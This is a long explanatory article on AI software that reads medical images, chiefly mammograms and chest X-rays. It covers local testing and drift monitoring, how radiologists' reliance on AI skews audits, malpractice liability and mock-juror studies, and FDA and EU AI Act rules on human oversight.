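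That paper reports PRAIM, the German study that Vara cites as important evidence for the certificate. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested the software as support for double reading by radiologists, not on its own. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without. They chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed. The result is encouraging for software used alongside radiologists, but it can't show how many cancers would be missed in mammograms that no radiologist reads.

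### Radiologists' objections and the patients with no radiologist

In 2020, the chairs of the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) set out the main objections to autonomous AI in a letter to the FDA. *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, by Ridley, reports that they asked the agency not to create a route to approval until hospitals had wider experience with supervised AI. They argued that scanners and scanning methods vary too much between hospitals, and that nobody had a reliable way to ensure that a program stayed accurate over time. They also doubted that software could take account of a patient's circumstances or detect a second disease that it wasn't designed to find.

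A site-by-site threshold and a system like ATMON now directly address the first two objections, but outside researchers have not yet shown that they work. The objection about other diseases still applies to any program with a fixed list of findings.

Many radiologists still oppose sending AI results to treating doctors without a radiologist's check. At the RSNA's 2025 meeting, Warren Gefter of Penn Medicine argued that AI was not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to read chest X-rays alone. Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania replied that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so reading them doesn't require a medical degree. In an informal poll by a radiology society's bulletin, 68.4% sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. The poll does not represent formal policy, and concern for their own jobs may have influenced some respondents.

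Jha's argument doesn't fit intensive care, where doctors may use a chest X-ray to decide whether a patient needs a chest tube. Eun Kyoung Hong, the Stanford radiologist, has a different standard for letting AI read alone: no hallucinations, consistent findings and clear legal rules. But banning AI from reading alone until it never hallucinates could leave some patients with a reader who makes more mistakes than the AI.

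The Tokyo residents missed more than a quarter of the pneumothoraces over 35 mm without software, and about one in nine with it. In a hospital with no radiologist at night, the alternative to the software is a resident working alone. Eye care has relied on a similar argument since 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR to look for diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs in primary care without a clinician interpreting the images.

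The case for using AI results without a radiologist's check is harder to make in European breast screening, where two radiologists already read each mammogram. A shortage could change that, because a programme that can no longer find two readers might reasonably compare the software with long delays instead. As long as it can find one, the GEMINI results suggest that it can save over a third of the work and still have a radiologist read every mammogram.

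The two American societies did support one use of autonomous AI in their letter. Software could look for osteoporosis, emphysema or fatty liver on scans that patients have for other reasons, and send the results straight to their doctors. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but the findings tend not to make it from the report to the patient's problem list. A family doctor who receives an osteoporosis result can check it with a bone density scan before prescribing anything. By contrast, if software clears a mammogram by mistake, the woman's doctor has no reason to order another test.

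## How hospitals test and monitor the tools

A single scan can't show how often a tool is wrong, so a hospital has to compare the tool's results with the truth on many scans, first in local validation and later in monitoring. Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand gave joint advice on both in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They tell hospitals to test each tool on their own patients before using it and to re-evaluate it at least once a year. They expect even an unchanged program to become less accurate as scanners, scan settings and patients change. They also cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check the accuracy of their AI tools.

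### Testing a tool before anyone uses it

When a hospital is considering software that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays, for example, its radiologists first choose the test cases. Consecutive X-rays from ordinary work are best for counting false flags, because they include the blurred images and odd cases that occur in practice. Few of them will show a pneumothorax, so the team may add older X-rays with a confirmed pneumothorax to measure sensitivity. It has to analyse the two sets separately, because pooling them would make pneumothorax seem more common, and the software's flags more reliable, than they are.

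Some hospitals can't fully test a tool. Brady and colleagues ask them to at least compare their scanners and patients with those in the maker's tests, and to be very cautious if these differ, for example when a children's hospital is considering a tool tested only on adults.

The team then needs a reference standard. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026), this should ideally be a pathology result or the patient's final outcome, but it may be the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging.

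The choice of standard can decide whether a tool passes. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, researchers ran a Siemens program on 990 lung-screening CT scans. It missed suspicious spots on 23 scans and put another six in too low a risk category, which gave it a sensitivity of 86%. When the researchers regraded those 29 scans by newer criteria from 2025, they judged all of them negative, so the program's results no longer counted as errors. The program also missed none of the cancers that doctors treated during the study period.

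Next, the software runs in shadow mode. It analyses new X-rays as they arrive, but radiologists and treating doctors can't see its results. This protects patients from an untested tool and keeps the radiologists' reports independent of it.

For the comparison, the Royal College suggests searching the reports for the word "pneumothorax", leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and having an expert review every X-ray on which the report and the software disagree. The table gives invented results for 5,000 X-rays.

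| | Software flags the X-ray | Software does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, mentioned in the report | 84 | 8 |
| Pneumothorax, missing from the report | 6 | Unknown |
| No pneumothorax found by anyone | 490 | 4,412 |

The software found 90 of the 98 confirmed pneumothoraces (92%), and the radiologists found 92 (94%). Any that both missed are among the 4,412 X-rays in the last row, so both rates may be too high.

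The Royal College defines the "enhanced detection rate" as the share of confirmed cases that only the software found. Here it is 6 of 98, or about 6%. This is the most the tool could add, because radiologists using it might reject some of the six flags or miss cases they had found alone.

To catch those six cases, radiologists would have to dismiss 490 false flags, about 82 for each case. That might be worthwhile if the six patients needed chest tubes, but hardly if their lungs would have healed without treatment. Brady and colleagues also recommend collecting "WOW cases", impressive catches that show radiologists the tool's value. These may win over sceptics, but a few memorable successes are a poor reason to buy software.

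Their approach to risk is more useful. For each kind of error, the hospital asks how often it happens, how likely someone is to notice and correct it, and what happens to the patient if nobody does. By these criteria, the 490 false flags are mostly a nuisance, while the eight misses are more dangerous because they are harder to notice.

### Why published accuracy does not transfer

Only 90 of the 580 flags in the invented test were right (16%), although the software's sensitivity and specificity were both about 90%. The maker could truthfully report a much higher share of correct flags from a test in which a larger share of patients had the disease. The next table applies a sensitivity and specificity of exactly 90% to two groups of 1,000 patients.

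| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 180 | 18 |
| False flags | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Missed patients | 20 | 2 |
| Share of unflagged patients who are healthy | 97.3% | 99.8% |

Radiologists at the two hospitals would form very different opinions of the same program. Most flags lead to a diagnosis at the first hospital, but five out of six are false at the second, where radiologists may start to dismiss them without checking them properly.

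Brady and colleagues advise hospitals to judge a tool by how often its positive and negative results are right among their own patients. They suggest running a pneumothorax tool only on X-rays of inpatients, who have the condition more often than outpatients. This makes a larger share of the flags correct, but outpatients then get no flags, including correct ones.

Sensitivity can also differ between hospitals because some see a larger share of easily detected cases, so a hospital cannot work out its own sensitivity from a single published figure. In the Tokyo intensive care study, the software found 97.4% of the pneumothoraces over 35 mm deep and 44.9% of the smaller ones. At those rates, it would find about 84% of all pneumothoraces in a hospital where three-quarters were large, and about 58% in one where a quarter were.

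### Changes in scanners, software and patients

A tool that passes its local test can fail later even if the tool itself hasn't changed. The Royal College describes a breast screening site where a routine software upgrade to the mammography system changed the contrast and processing of the images. The AI program then flagged nearly half of the women for recall, three times as many as before. The team set a new threshold for the upgraded system, which brought the recall rate back to normal while sensitivity remained high.

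The College's second example involves a change to the AI itself, an update to a program that measures lung nodules on CT. A hospital ran the old and new versions on the same scans. The number of nodules differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the sizes differed enough to alter the follow-up plan. This comparison shows how much the update changed the results, but the hospital still needs a reference standard to tell which version is right.

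Software updates are common. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received new versions. Since October 2024, UK rules have required hospitals to keep a list of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT and other images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year it was installed. MRI tools are exempt, but the College recommends listing them too. Without such a list, a hospital that notices a sudden change in results may struggle to connect it with an update.

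The patients can change as well. If a hospital starts taking X-rays for family doctors, it will probably see more healthy people, and a smaller share of the software's flags will be right. A radiologist might then wrongly conclude that the software has got worse.

Some failures don't affect the accuracy figures. The Royal College gives a hypothetical case in which a child with bleeding in the skull has a CT scan at a hospital that uses AI to prioritise urgent head scans. The tool is not approved for children, so it doesn't move the scan up the list. The radiographer sees the abnormality but assumes the software will flag it, and the report comes several hours late. An audit of the tool's accuracy in adults would miss this failure, so the hospital also has to check which scans the software skips and whether staff understand its limits.

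### How many scans it takes to notice a decline

A fall in sensitivity is much harder to notice than a threefold rise in recalls. If 2% of patients have a disease, a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 11.6% of scans. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it misses twice as many patients with the disease but still flags 11.4% of scans. Hospitals can easily track the flag rate, and the Royal College suggests doing so between full audits, but a fall in sensitivity like this would barely show.

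To detect the fall directly, a hospital needs enough patients who are known to have the disease. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, the usual formula gives the number of confirmed cases:

(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms in a two-sided test, meaning a test for a change in either direction. The 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs about 4,300 scans to collect 86 cases. The table shows how quickly the number grows as the fall gets smaller.

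| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Scans if 20% have the disease | Scans if 2% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 80% | 86 | 430 | 4,300 |
| 85% | 316 | 1,580 | 15,800 |

These numbers are optimistic unless the hospital knows that the original sensitivity was exactly 90%. If it has to estimate both the old and the new sensitivity from samples of equal size, it needs about 199 confirmed cases in each sample, or nearly 10,000 scans before the change and as many after it.

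At 50 scans a day, 4,300 scans take 86 days. Over that time, the weakened tool would miss about 17 patients instead of nine. The hospital also has to find the patients the tool missed, so someone would have to read thousands of unflagged scans without relying on the software. Departments buy the tool to save time, and few can spare the hours for this review.

The Royal College lets each hospital decide how many cases to audit and asks for more frequent audits of riskier tools. For example, it suggests that a targeted review might follow if disagreement between the software and radiologists on pneumothorax rose from 3% to 8% over two audits. In audits of 100 cases each, this would mean a rise from three disagreements to eight, which could easily be due to chance. Detecting such a rise reliably would take more than 300 cases in each audit.

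### When the radiologist has already seen the AI result

Hospitals can instead compare AI results automatically with radiologists' reports, which already exist. Brady and colleagues accept the final report as a substitute for the truth in continuous monitoring, but caution that it may be weaker evidence than the labels from the original validation. The comparison is reasonably fair in shadow mode, when radiologists don't see the AI result. Once they see it before writing their reports, a miss by the software can lead them to miss the same finding, and the comparison then counts this as agreement.

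Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the software flags 80 of them. Suppose also that radiologists accept all 80 flags and catch some of the 20 cases the software missed. The first catch rate in the table is that of the breast screeners in the eye-tracking experiment when they worked without AI, and the second is their rate with AI.

| Share of the software's misses that radiologists catch | Cases in the reports | Software's apparent sensitivity |
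|---|---|---|
| 71% | 94 | 85% |
| 39% | 88 | 91% |
| None | 80 | 100% |

The software's true sensitivity is 80% in every row, but its apparent sensitivity rises as radiologists check its negative results less carefully, and reaches 100% if they stop checking. The same effect makes a decline look smaller. If radiologists catch 39% of the software's misses, a fall in true sensitivity from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from about 96% to 91%.

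A drop in agreement can still reveal a sudden fault, such as a burst of false flags that radiologists reject. But to measure sensitivity, the hospital needs some readings that the AI hasn't influenced. It could hide the AI's result on a random sample of scans until the radiologist has recorded a first reading, then reveal it before the report goes out so that those patients still benefit from the software.

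A reference standard can also favour software trained on it. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested this in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with AI help and once without, four weeks apart. About half of the students started with the AI. The researchers had trained the AI on labels from the same public collection as the X-rays, and they chose the 50 X-rays so that the AI was right on 70% of them.

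By the collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. A qualified radiologist and two trainees then graded the 50 X-rays without seeing the labels and concluded that 23 showed neither a clearly healthy nor a clearly diseased knee. On the other 27, the students' accuracy as measured by these three readers' grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

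Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 doubtful images. On these, seeing the AI's answer led students to change 116 decisions to match the collection's label and 26 to contradict it. The AI had learned how the collection labelled doubtful cases, so students who followed its answers scored better on a test marked by the same rules. When the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the doubtful ones as either all healthy or all diseased, the gain was not significant in either case.

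The panel isn't a reliable standard either, because its members often disagreed before they discussed the images. The experiment therefore can't show which set of labels was closer to the truth. High-school students are also a poor guide to how radiologists behave, but the scoring problem doesn't depend on who reads the images. A hospital may mistake agreement for accuracy if it tests a program against labels from the program's own training source, or against reports written with the program's help.

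### Comparing hospitals through a registry

One hospital may wait months for 86 confirmed cases, but 20 similar hospitals that pool their data need only four or five each. In November 2024, the American College of Radiology launched Assess-AI, a registry that collects AI results along with details of the patient, the exam and the radiologist's report, and compares each site with others that use the same or similar products. According to The ICE Community, the registry covers conditions including bleeding in the skull, clots in the lung arteries, collapsed lung and blockages in the large arteries that supply the brain.

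A registry can help locate the cause of a problem. If a program's results change at one hospital but stay steady at others using the same version, the likely cause is local, such as a new scanner. If they change everywhere after an update, the update is the most likely cause.

The registry measures accuracy largely by agreement with radiologists' reports, according to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*. But the AI can influence those reports, and a national average doesn't correct for that. If radiologists at every site miss the cancers that the software leaves unmarked, every site's results will look normal.

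Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that only four health systems were fully connected to the registry, while dozens more were signing contracts or preparing to join. In 2026, the American College of Radiology also approved its first formal guidance on imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence* covers testing the tools at the hospital before use and monitoring them afterwards.

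### Looking again after the report is signed

Software can also search for missed findings after the radiologist has finished. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested this on 25,104 past X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. A program from Oxipit, the maker of ChestLink, analysed the images and the signed reports. It flagged an X-ray if it detected an important abnormality that the report didn't mention.

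| Stage | X-rays remaining |
|---|---|
| Analysed by the software | 25,104 |
| Flagged for a possible missed finding | 5,289 |
| Judged clinically relevant by Oxipit's radiologist | 47 |
| Confirmed by the hospitals' own radiologists | 35 |

Of the 35 confirmed misses, 25 were lung nodules or masses, six were small pneumothoraces and four were areas of consolidation. One was in a 63-year-old patient with ovarian cancer whose X-ray was originally reported as normal. A CT scan confirmed a spot in the lung, which proved to be a metastasis.

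Oxipit's radiologist reviewed all 5,289 flagged X-rays in under five hours, at about three seconds each. Most flags were obviously wrong or trivial. Some arose because the report used a general phrase such as "known extensive disease" instead of listing each finding. The reviewer couldn't see earlier scans, and three of the 12 findings that the hospitals rejected were already known and unchanged.

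One confirmed miss in about 700 X-rays is a low rate, but the true rate may be higher. The reviewer may have dismissed some real findings at three seconds each, and the audit couldn't detect anything that both the software and the radiologist had missed. It also left out bedside X-rays and any nodule that a radiologist had described but wrongly called harmless.

More selective software can reduce the work. Topff and colleagues cite a program that looked for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on 19,246 emergency CT scans. It flagged only 50, and radiologists added a correction to 34 of the reports. The Dutch program looked for several diseases on X-rays, where shadows overlap, so it was likely to raise more false flags.

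The Dutch audit counted findings that radiologists had missed. To find AI errors that passed a radiologist's check, a hospital would need to use a different program from the one used for the original reading. The same program would miss the same nodules again, and the audit would mostly turn up marks that radiologists had already seen and dismissed.

A confirmed miss helps the patient only if the treating doctor hears about it. Radiologists usually report it in an addendum to the original report, but few addenda concern missed disease. Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, searched a database of 13 million radiology reports and found 3,469 chest X-ray reports with an addendum from 1999 to 2021. After they excluded addenda about typing errors, wrong templates and similar problems, there were 279 patients whose addendum corrected a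 missed finding or a confusion of left and right.

An addendum can also go unread. A doctor who read the report three weeks earlier has no reason to open it again, and may already have copied its conclusion into the patient's notes, as many of the French doctors surveyed did. Topff and colleagues warn that radiologists need to learn of missed findings promptly, but they couldn't test how quickly a warning would reach anyone because some of their X-rays were from 2018.

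The Royal College tells hospitals to discuss AI errors at departmental learning meetings and to report adverse incidents to the UK regulator. It leaves hospitals to decide how to communicate audit results. A sensible local rule would be for the radiologist to phone the treating doctor whenever a missed finding could change treatment.

### What is known about harm to patients

Little has been recorded about patients harmed by an AI reading that a radiologist had checked, and nobody knows how often it happens. *From model failure to system harm* reports that the literature has no single estimate of AI-related harm that accounts for how many patients were exposed. It cites an analysis of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning, of which 16%, or about 43, described harm and another 4% described near misses. These figures don't show whether a doctor had checked the result first.

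Product recalls give a rough idea of how often the tools have faults. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were recalled, 182 times in total, most commonly because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall means that someone found a fault in a product, but the fault may not have reached a patient.

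The Royal College mentions one individual failure, in which a triage tool missed bleeding in a child's skull. The American College of Radiology described it in a public warning in 2022. The Royal College doesn't say whether anyone relied on the result or whether the child was harmed.

The small number of recorded cases is weak evidence that harm is rare. In the United States, the FDA collects reports of device problems in a database called MAUDE. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart catheters, warns that the database misses many events and doesn't record how often doctors use a device, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it.

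AI errors are probably even harder to capture in reports of device problems than faulty catheters. A broken catheter visibly malfunctions, whereas a program with 90% sensitivity is working as advertised when it misses one in ten patients with cancer. A radiologist who overlooks the same cancer may see only an ordinary human error. The cancer may be found two years later, after the hospital has updated the software. The radiologist's signed report probably doesn't mention AI, so the treating doctor has no reason to report a device problem.

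Doctors may also work around a bad tool instead of reporting it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a hypothetical triage product that doctors find useless and ignore without filing a report, so neither researchers nor regulators learn of the problem. In Europe, only 29% of the hospitals, departments and doctors using medical AI consider themselves familiar with the rules on devices and their surveillance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *12 key points to remember for AI deployment*.

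The Royal College defines an adverse incident broadly, as any event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Under that definition, a hospital should report a cancer that the radiologist missed if the software's failure to mark it affected the diagnosis. To establish that, the hospital would need to have kept the AI result, the software version and a record of whether the radiologist saw the result before signing the report.

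## Who is responsible when a wrong result is passed on

A patient who sues over a missed disease needs much the same records as a hospital reporting an AI error, and must also decide whom to sue. Four parties may have influenced the result, and each controlled a different part of it.

| | What they control | What a patient might allege |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The case check and the final report | A careful radiologist would have found the disease |
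| Treating doctor | The treatment, and any questions to the radiologist | The doctor acted on a report that didn't fit the symptoms |
| Hospital | The choice of tool, its testing and monitoring, and the number of scans per shift | The hospital kept an unsuitable tool or left too little time for checking |
| Manufacturer | The software, its updates and its instructions | The software was defective, or the maker hid a known weakness |

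To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused an injury. An error alone isn't enough, because a careful radiologist can overlook a 3 mm aneurysm, and a program can miss one without being defective. Causation is also hard to prove when the radiologist and the software both missed the same disease. The software's maker can argue that the radiologist was supposed to search the whole scan, and the radiologist that the hospital bought the software to speed up reading.

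### The law in the United States, the UK and the EU

In the United States, negligence is mostly a matter of state law, and a jury often decides. Radiologists are judged against what a reasonably prudent radiologist would have done, according to a malpractice guide from AJMC (2026), a managed care journal's news site. Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, but many radiologists work for separate companies, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable.

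A manufacturer's liability depends partly on how its product reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route, which compares a device with an older one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it barred most such claims over devices with premarket approval, because the FDA examines their safety directly. Nearly all radiology AI was cleared through 510(k), so its makers usually can't use FDA clearance to block a lawsuit. But in many states, a device maker meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, so a warning in the manual about small aneurysms can shift the blame to the radiologist.

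Few courts had ruled on these questions when Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed US liability for medical AI in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, so they had to draw largely on cases about older kinds of software.

In England, judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, doctors aren't negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. A radiologist could point to colleagues who use the same tool in the same way. But since *Bolitho* (1997), a judge can reject a common practice that doesn't stand up to logical analysis. Cutting short the search of a scan whenever the software marks nothing might be one such practice. NHS hospitals normally pay the compensation for their staff's mistakes. Claims against manufacturers are less certain, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written for physical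 goods and may not cover software sold on its own.

EU countries have their own rules on medical negligence. Sweden, for example, has a patient insurance scheme that compensates avoidable injuries without requiring proof that anyone was negligent. Product liability rules are more uniform. A revised EU directive explicitly treats software as a product, and patients don't have to prove fault if they show that the software was defective and caused an injury. Judges can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult. The directive covers only products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet been able to apply it to an AI reading.

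### What mock jurors think of a radiologist who overrules the AI

Researchers have tried to predict how American juries will react by giving members of the public invented cases. In an early study by Tobia and colleagues, potential jurors were surprisingly favourable to the use of AI in treatment decisions, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

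Michael Bernstein, the psychologist whose chest X-ray experiment used false AI labels, later studied how people judge radiologists' liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a case in which the radiologist and the AI both missed a brain bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient. Only a third did when the researchers told them the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of AI-cleared scans that contain disease. That rate is 3 of 779, or 0.4%, in the invented aneurysm example.

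That drop has two possible explanations. The rate may have reminded participants that software makes mistakes, or it may have suggested that the bleed was very hard to see, since even a program that rarely misses one had missed it.

The same study found that AI weakened the radiologist's defence when it had detected a bleed that the radiologist missed. Bernstein and colleagues examined this situation again in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. They recruited 282 adults online and gave them a case in which a 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wanted to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding, and ordered a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received the drug, and the bleed grew and caused irreversible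 brain damage.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI result already visible. In the second, the radiologist read it without AI, then again with the result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the researchers instructed participants that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. Participants then decided whether the radiologist in their version had met that duty.

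The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it twice. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after one reading, but the preprint's figures give 41%.

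After two readings, the result was close to what earlier scenarios without AI had produced. Reading twice therefore seems to remove the penalty for overruling a correct AI, but not to make the radiologist any safer than working without AI.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine, but in this case the radiologist had overruled the machine. Participants seem more likely to have seen a second look as extra care, or to have found an opinion formed before the AI result easier to believe.

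### Reading time against legal risk

In an interview for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that reading a scan twice takes longer but lowers the radiologist's legal risk if a disease is missed. He thinks each practice has to decide for itself whether the lower risk is worth the extra time.

The first reading adds time to every scan, but it has a legal benefit only when a radiologist misses something, the patient is harmed and a claim follows. If it added 30 seconds to each of 10,000 scans a year, it would take 83 hours. A department might read only its riskiest scans twice, such as head CTs done before giving a clot-dissolving drug, but a lawyer could then ask why the harmed patient's scan was read only once.

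Reading twice may also do more to protect the radiologist legally than to protect the patient, since reading the scan before seeing the AI's grade hardly reduced the influence of wrong grades in the Milan experiment. A practice that adopts reading twice for legal reasons still has to find out whether it catches more disease.

The mock jurors' answers are a rough guide to real verdicts. They read a short description, heard no expert witnesses and did not have to persuade other jurors. They judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, whereas a real jury also has to decide whether the mistake caused the injury. The 2026 experiment didn't include a case in which the AI had missed the bleed, so it can't show whether two readings would help in such a case. The experiment is also of little use in England, where no jury would hear the case.

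Even so, lawyers settle many claims based on how they expect a jury to decide. Radiologists may change their behaviour for the same reason, and two in the Munich experiment expected to. Patients rarely sue over an unnecessary MRI, so fear of liability pushes radiologists towards accepting the AI's false marks.

### Image analysis under the FDA's 2026 guidance

The FDA regulates products and generally leaves it to doctors and hospitals how to use them. It influences human checking mainly by deciding which software needs its review and what that software is for. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains when software that advises health professionals falls outside its control. The software has to meet four conditions:

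- It doesn't analyse a medical image or certain other signals from the body.
- It works from medical information, such as test results, reports or guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Any software that analyses a scan fails the first condition, even if it only measures a structure or enhances the picture. So all software that produces AI readings remains a medical device.

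The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules on a program that turns a radiologist's own findings into a summary with a diagnosis, as long as a professional reviews and finalises the summary. If the program also analyses the images, the rules apply in full. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes the Harvard researcher Bill Lotter, who expects little change for traditional radiology AI but sees two reversals of the agency's 2022 position. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, likewise finds no fundamental deregulation.

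An error can still pass from regulated software into unregulated software. The FDA counts radiology reports as medical information, along with summaries of AI output such as "twelve CAD annotations are present". In one FDA example, software that can avoid device regulation searches a report for signs of weak bones and lists follow-up options for the doctor. If the report is wrong, such a program can recommend follow-up based on the mistake without analyzing the scan.

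The fourth condition comes closest to a rule on human oversight. According to the FDA, software for urgent decisions can't meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. Stroke alert software already counted as a device because it analyses images, but the same reasoning applies to the neurologist who receives an alert. The guidance keeps the software under FDA review but doesn't give the neurologist more time.

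### The petition to skip premarket review

On 22 October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review. An FDA notice lists the four types of software: diagnosis of suspected cancers, image analysis, triage, and combined detection and diagnosis. The petition proposed that makers who already held a clearance for one type of device could sell new devices of that type without review, under certain conditions. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* notes that one condition was that users be trained to read the images without the device. The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would let entirely new products into clinical use, as well as small changes to existing ones.

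The FDA denied a petition for a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI devices on 1 April 2026, after receiving more than 45 comments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The petition had claimed that radiologists would "readily" detect changes affecting a tool's safety by looking at the images or through routine testing. In the decision letter, quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA replied that an individual patient's true diagnosis may not be known until after the software's output has led to a wrong one. For example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether the software's mark on a screening mammogram is correct.

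The FDA also had evidence from its own reviews. Over several years, it had put every 510(k) application under one product code on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of these applicants already had a product on the market, which is a good argument against treating one clearance as proof that a company will test its next product properly. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency also concluded it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

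In its response, *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033 and claims that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. A slow review does harm if it delays a useful tool. The FDA suggested using a predetermined change control plan instead, in which the maker gets advance approval for specified updates.

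### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

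These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2027, but an amendment moved the date to 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* says the new date covers AI devices that an independent body must assess before sale.

Germany and other member states wanted to apply the AI requirements only through existing product laws. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed to this only for machinery, so medical devices remain under both sets of rules. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the AI Act's requirements can be limited because medical device law already gives equal or better protection. Hospitals may not know the exact duties until a year before they apply.

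Many AI tools already in use may escape the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Before the law was final, Soares (2026) wrote in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems sold before the deadline would have to comply only if their makers changed them significantly, and that systems intended for public authorities would have a separate deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the final law keeps a grace period for older systems and clarifies its scope. Makers often update radiology AI, so how many tools escape the requirements will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

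Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that the human overseer must catch. A hospital could train its radiologists about automation bias and give them a button to reject any mark, and they could still miss most of the cancers that the software leaves unmarked, as the breast screeners in the eye-tracking experiment did.

### Blame without control

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight* (2022), Ben Green argues that people often can't perform the oversight that policies on government algorithms expect of them, and that these policies then make flawed software look safer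 than it is.

The argument, as applied to radiology, starts from the premise that blaming someone for an error is fair only if they had a reasonable chance to prevent it. A radiologist needs time and information to do that, and some AI readings don't provide the information. No radiologist can confirm a hippocampus volume to within a few per cent by eye, or see a lesion that reconstruction software has erased.

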